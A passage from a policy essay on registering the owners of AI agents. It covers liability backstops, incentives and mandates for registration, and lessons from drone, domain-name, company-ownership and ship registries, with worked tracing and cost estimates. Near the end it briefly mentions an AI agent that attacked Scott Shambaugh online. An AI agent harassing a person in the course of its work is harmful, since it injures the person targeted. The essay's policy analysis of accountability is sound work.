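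Governments have provided backstops before. The US has limited and shared the liability of nuclear plant operators since 1957, and it has helped to cover terrorism losses since 2002. CSIS notes that nuclear power was easier to deal with, because there are only about a hundred American reactors, all in known locations. A faulty model might cause small losses at thousands of businesses in different industries, and somebody would have to establish that the losses had the same cause. The model and version recorded in each registry entry would help with that.

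A free government guarantee would give developers even less reason to prevent these failures. The government could instead charge each developer a fee that rises with the number of registered agents using its model and falls if the developer can show that it tests updates on a small group of agents first. Such testing would also limit the damage. If the faulty update had gone to ten copies first, and the company had caught the problem before updating the other 990, the loss would have been $200,000, within the $1 million limit.

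## Getting agents registered and testing whether the register works

Deposits, fees and insurance checks apply only to owners who register. The travel company would probably register, because it wants hotels to trust its bookings. Daniel would either not register or give a false name. A registry therefore needs a way to bring in owners who gain little from joining and to check whether its entries identify real people.

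### Four routes onto the register

Voluntary adoption is the cheapest route, and Hadfield and colleagues would start there. Chan and colleagues point out that secure website connections became normal without central enforcement, through pressure from browsers and search engines. But website certificates became free partly because issuers usually check only that the applicant controls the web address. An ownership registry also has to check the applicant's identity, which is the most expensive part of running it.

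Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption will be enough, partly because strangers whom an agent harms had no chance to insist on a registered one. An agent can also present false credentials. Some businesses, such as those that launder money, would rather not know who their customers are. Others will avoid checking because it costs money and because a business that never checked is harder to blame.

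Legal benefits could encourage more owners to register their agents. Werbach would offer limited liability, but this partly comes at victims' expense. It would be safer to offer registered owners higher spending limits and fewer repeated identity checks. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an agent that shows an ID skip a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep software out. These benefits would appeal to honest owners but not much to Daniel.

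Services could also restrict unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests such an agent can make. The service itself has to enforce the limit, because anyone can write connecting software that doesn't ask for an ID. A hotel might allow an agent without an ID 20 searches an hour but require an ID to book.

But an agent can still pass as a human by using an ordinary browser. To prevent this, the hotel would have to ask every visitor to prove they were human, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that such checks burden people. Services should therefore ask for identifiers mainly where humans already identify themselves, such as when opening an account.

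The last route is a legal duty to check an agent's credentials. Arbel and colleagues would make a business that failed to check share liability for any harm the agent causes, and would shut unregistered agents out of the ordinary financial system. This would affect even businesses that prefer not to know who owns an agent, but it would do less about an agent on a foreign server that deals only with other people who want to hide.

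These routes work best in sequence. Governments could begin with a voluntary register that offers benefits, test it, and then require registration for agents that make payments or sign contracts. If registration were mandatory from the start, millions of honest owners would pay for a register before anyone knew whether it could be used to trace scammers.

### What existing registers have achieved

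#### Drones

In January 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the Remote ID rule, which requires most drones to broadcast an identifier and their position. Operators had to comply by September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcing the rule until March 2024.

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA, found that 50% of commercial drone registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31% of recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169) had Remote ID by April 2025. Some of the drones without it may have flown legally at sites that don't require it. But the figures leave out unregistered drones, whose owners are probably less likely to comply.

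The researchers also placed receivers near airports and other aviation sites. The receivers had a range of at most about ten miles and detected only drones that were broadcasting, so they couldn't show how many drones flew without broadcasting. Testers of an agent registry would have the same problem if they sampled only messages that carried identifiers.

About a third of the drones in the sample were in the lightest class, under 250 grams, and activity in that class was rising. Recreational fliers don't have to register drones that light. The exemption may not be why they are popular, since small drones are also cheap and easy to carry, but people designing an agent registry should expect some owners to keep their agents just below any registration threshold.

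Tracing was slow even when a drone had an identifier. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report from Congress's audit office, explains that police had to send the identifier to one of 25 FAA agents, who typically replied within 48 hours by the FAA's estimate. Nearly 90% of the flights that ASSURE timed lasted less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said going through these agents would significantly delay their response, and the local police it contacted knew little about Remote ID. GAO chose its interviewees partly from FAA committees, so they may not be typical.

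Agents are easier to monitor in one respect. Each message arrives at a computer that can record the identifier or refuse the request, so nobody has to be nearby. But the office that looks up the owner could be just as slow.

#### Domain names

Whois is the system for looking up who registered an internet domain. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, has paid for several studies of its accuracy, and the results depend heavily on what counts as accurate.

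A 2010 study checked 1,419 domain name records against sources such as postal records and phone listings (IT Pro, *ICANN*). It found that 23% were fully accurate and 8% were patently false, but about 75% eventually led to the registrant (PR Newswire, *Authoritative Study of Domain Name Data Accuracy Released*, 2010). Later surveys sampled about 12,000 records. *Survey says most Whois records "accurate"* (Murphy, 2016) reported that 97% had a working email address or phone number. ICANN (2018) found that 82.2% had an email address, phone number and postal address in the correct format.

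| What counted as accurate | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Every detail is correct (2010) | 23% |
| Researchers could eventually reach the registrant (2010) | About 75% |
| All contact details are in the correct format (2018) | 82.2% |
| An email address or phone number works (2016) | 97% |

ICANN's later surveys tested whether contact details were correctly formatted and whether they worked, for example whether an email address contained an @ sign and whether the phone rang (ICANN, 2023). An entry that passes both tests can still name the wrong person.

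Clayton and Mansfield compared honest and criminal registrants in *A Study of Whois Privacy and Proxy Service Abuse*. They sampled 1,453 domains from different groups of websites and had callers phone the registrants in their own languages. They classed a registrant as impossible to reach if the record used a service that hides the owner's details, if it had no plausible phone number, if the number didn't connect, or if the person who answered denied registering the domain.

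| Group of domains | Used a privacy or proxy service | Impossible to reach by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Legal pharmacies | 8.8% | 24.2% |
| Banks | 28.2% | 44.6% |
| Legal adult websites | 44.2% | 55.1% |
| Advance-fee scams | 46.5% | 88.9% |
| Unlicensed pharmacies | 54.8% | 91.8% |
| Domains registered for phishing | 31.2% | 92.5% |

Phishers used privacy services much less than unlicensed pharmacies did, but they were just as hard to reach because they gave bad contact details instead. A ban on pseudonyms would probably lead many criminals to lie and would expose the banks and adult websites that had lawful reasons for privacy.

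A domain owner who can't be reached by phone may still be traceable, since police can ask the company that sold the domain how the buyer paid. The study also dates from 2012 and 2013, and a registry that checked identity documents should do better than one that relied on a web form. Even false entries can be useful. Clayton and Mansfield note that patterns in invented details can link one criminal's domains, and that some criminals used their real names early in their careers, so an agent registry has good reason to keep its old entries.

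Public access to Whois data has since shrunk. Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* found that the share of registrants whom the public couldn't identify rose from 24% to 86.5% after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Interisle estimates that registrars hid perhaps five times as much as the law required. DNSRF's *Privacy/Proxy Services* found that owner data was not directly available for 88% of abusive domains. The two samples aren't fully comparable, but the similar figures suggest that a hidden owner name had become almost useless as a warning sign of abuse.

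Criminals also buy domains in bulk. Interisle's *Criminal Abuse of Domain Names* examined cases where security groups blocked many thousands of domains in a short time. An agent registry could limit how many entries a new owner may create in a day.

Domain names are probably the closest comparison to agents, because criminals can register and use them from anywhere. But agents are harder for a register to cover, because they work without being registered and domains don't.

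#### Company owners

Under the US Corporate Transparency Act, most small companies had to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned them. Reporting began in January 2024. The Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, expected about 32.6 million companies to report in the first year and estimated that reporting would cost a company with a simple structure about $85. The database was not public, and FinCEN did not independently verify what companies reported.

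In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting. That left only foreign companies registered to do business there, well under 1% of the original number. The database still worked, but it no longer covered most of the companies Congress had written the law for. This is another reason for an agent registry to ask for the name of a human behind each company, since the government may not have that name.

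Britain's register of company owners is public, but for years nobody verified the entries. In 2018 the anti-corruption group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Identity checks became compulsory for new owners and directors in November 2025.

A company doesn't legally exist until a government office registers it, so the office at least knows how many companies there are. Governments don't have this advantage with agents.

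#### Ships

A ship's flag shows which country has registered it and is supposed to supervise it. The owner can choose almost any country that will accept the ship. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, although many of the ships' owners are based elsewhere. Registries compete for fees, which gives them a reason to ask few questions, and a ship that loses one flag can often get another.

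Some ships falsely claim a country's flag. In April 2025, Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* for sailing without a valid flag. Officials could board it because ships have to pass through some country's waters. The ship also has an International Maritime Organization number that stays the same when its name, owner or flag changes.

Unlike a ship, an agent has no physical body to mark with a number, and it could change registries in seconds. But it still has to use banks, hosting providers and websites, which can check its registration much as a port checks a ship's papers.

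### Who would run the register

A public authority should set the rules, keep the official list and decide on suspensions, while accredited companies check owners' identities. Arbel and colleagues note that US states already register companies and could extend those systems to agents, although a single national register would be easier to search.

The companies that check identities would earn fees from the owners they approve, so they would have a reason to be lenient. Each could pay a deposit to the authority and lose part of it if an audit found too many false entries. The authority should also do its own audits, because a company that chose its own auditor could choose a lenient one.

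Countries would then have to decide which foreign registers to trust. EU countries already do something similar with electronic identity schemes. They review each other's schemes, and their public services must accept any scheme that meets a set standard. Arbel and colleagues propose mutual recognition for agent-run companies that meet minimum standards, and they expect that large jurisdictions acting alone would encourage others to adopt compatible rules.

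Each agent's identifier could begin with a code for its home register. If Daniel had registered in Estonia, the guesthouse would complain to the Portuguese register, which would forward the complaint to the Estonian one. Recognised registers should share suspensions automatically, because a scam can spread within minutes. They should disclose names only on request, and only if the alleged conduct is also unlawful in the home country. Otherwise, a government could use the system to identify its critics abroad.

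Recognition should also be easy to lose. European and Canadian port authorities grade flags by how often inspectors have detained their ships over three years, and they inspect ships from badly rated flags more often. Services could likewise ask for more proof from agents whose home register has performed poorly in tests.

### Why 90% coverage may trace only 73% of actions

Suppose that 90% of agents are registered, 90% of entries are accurate, and 90% of actions carry a usable identifier. If these are independent and all agents are equally active, the share of actions that investigators can trace is

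0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. Independence matters a good deal. If all three failures affected the same actions, the share would be 90%. If no action suffered from more than one failure, it would be 70%. The calculation should also count actions, not agents, because one unregistered agent can send a million messages.

Among harmful agents, the failures are likely to coincide. Somebody planning a scam has a reason to avoid registering, to lie if they must register, and to leave off the identifier whenever a service allows it. Suppose only 30% of malicious agents are registered, 10% of their entries are accurate (about the share of criminal registrants whom Clayton and Mansfield did not class as impossible to reach), and half their actions carry an identifier:

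0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015

Investigators could then trace 1.5% of malicious actions. If one action in 1,000 is malicious, they could still trace about 73% of all actions, so a register could perform well on average while failing almost completely against scammers.

The 73% may be about right for accidents, because an honest owner whose agent malfunctions has usually registered it properly. If half of all harmful actions were accidents and half malicious, investigators could trace about 37% of the total.

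A stolen identifier can make the results look better than they are, because the trace leads quickly to a real person who didn't send the message. Testers should count that as a failure. People may also lend their identifiers, although Chan and colleagues think some will hesitate because the borrower could damage the identifier's reputation. It is harder to stop people from buying something with their own identifier and giving it to someone else, which Chan and colleagues compare to buying alcohol for a minor.

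### An acceptance test

Before governments make registration compulsory, independent testers should run a trial and publish the results. The pass marks below are suggestions.

| Measure | How to test it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Actions traced to the right person | Sample payments, contracts and messages from services' logs, with or without identifiers, and ask the named owner to confirm | 70% overall, with a separate published figure for harmful actions |
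| Time to trace | Measure from the complaint to the confirmed name | One hour in emergencies; 95% of other cases within a day |
| False owner data | Recheck 1,000 random entries against documents and contact each owner | Under 10% |
| Time for revocation to take effect | Suspend test agents and have them keep making requests | One minute for payments; 15 minutes for other actions |
| Wrongful suspensions | Have outside reviewers re-examine a random sample | Under 5% of suspensions that last more than a day |
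| Cost per registrant | Add the registry's costs, owners' time and services' costs, then divide by the number of owners | Under €20 a year |

A sample of about 840 actions would estimate a 73% tracing rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. But if one action in 1,000 is harmful, the sample would probably contain at most one harmful action, so testers would need a second sample taken from police and bank fraud reports. They should also try to register under false names, with the authority's permission, and count how often they succeed.

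The revocation test has to include the services that check identifiers, because a correct list of suspended agents is useless if nobody consults it. In 2015, Yabing Liu and colleagues tested how 30 combinations of browser and operating system handled cancelled website certificates. Many browsers didn't check for cancellation, and none of the mobile ones did.

The test for wrongful suspensions leaves out short pauses because it can be reasonable to pause an agent for an hour on weak evidence. Longer suspensions need better evidence, particularly if software chooses which agents to suspend. Suppose 1,000 of a million agents are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 harmful agents and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of its warnings would be wrong. Successful appeals would reveal only some of the mistakes, since many small owners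 would give up or never learn how to appeal.

The cost target falls between two American examples. Registering a drone costs $5 for three years, but the FAA does little to verify who the owner is. FinCEN estimated that a company's first report would cost $85, most of it the value of people's time.

### What registration would cost honest owners

If a million owners each cost the system €20 a year, the total is €20 million, equal to 50,000 losses the size of the guesthouse's. If every successful trace led to full repayment and tracing had no other benefit, the registry would break even at about 69,000 such accidents a year, using the 73% success rate. At the 1.5% rate for scams, breaking even would take about 3.3 million scams of the same size a year.

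This calculation leaves out deterrence, which could be the main benefit if the risk of being caught stopped some people from running scams. It also leaves out larger losses, although the victim of a large accident can often find the company responsible without a registry. Still, the calculation suggests that a registry would help victims of honest owners' mistakes more than victims of fraud, unless the registry also made false registration difficult.

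Connecting a product to the registry would cost small developers more per customer. If the work costs €5,000, a company with a million customers pays half a cent per customer, and one with 50 customers pays €100 per customer. Free connecting software would reduce this difference. The registry could also let hosting companies handle registration for small developers.

A duty on developers to register every copy would in practice ban open-weight models (those with published weights), because their developers can't know who runs them. The duty should fall on whoever runs an agent that acts on other people's systems. Those users need a simple way to register. Chan and colleagues warn that without one, services may lock them out or force them to use a commercial deployer. Popular programs for running open models could include a registration form.

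Privacy harms also fall mostly on people who tell the truth. Leontiadis and Christin (2014) note that honest domain owners may suffer from misuse of their Whois data, while malicious ones often give false details. Chan and colleagues warn that services could use information attached to an agent's ID to rank its user and unfairly refuse service to some groups. A registry could reduce this risk by confirming only that an owner exists and that the agent is not suspended.

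Anonymous speech needs stronger protection. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and a duty to register every agent that publishes opinions might well fail for similar reasons. South Korea tried a similar rule for humans from 2007, requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The share of malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point in the following year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one company's websites, and in 2012 the country's Constitutional Court struck down the law.

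An agent that only publishes text should therefore be exempt, even though it can do harm, as Scott Shambaugh found when an agent attacked him online. A court could still order the website or host to disclose what it knew about the operator. The exemption should end when the agent asks for money, makes a contract or logs in to someone else's system. Its owner is then doing more than speaking, and the other side has a better claim to know who the owner is.
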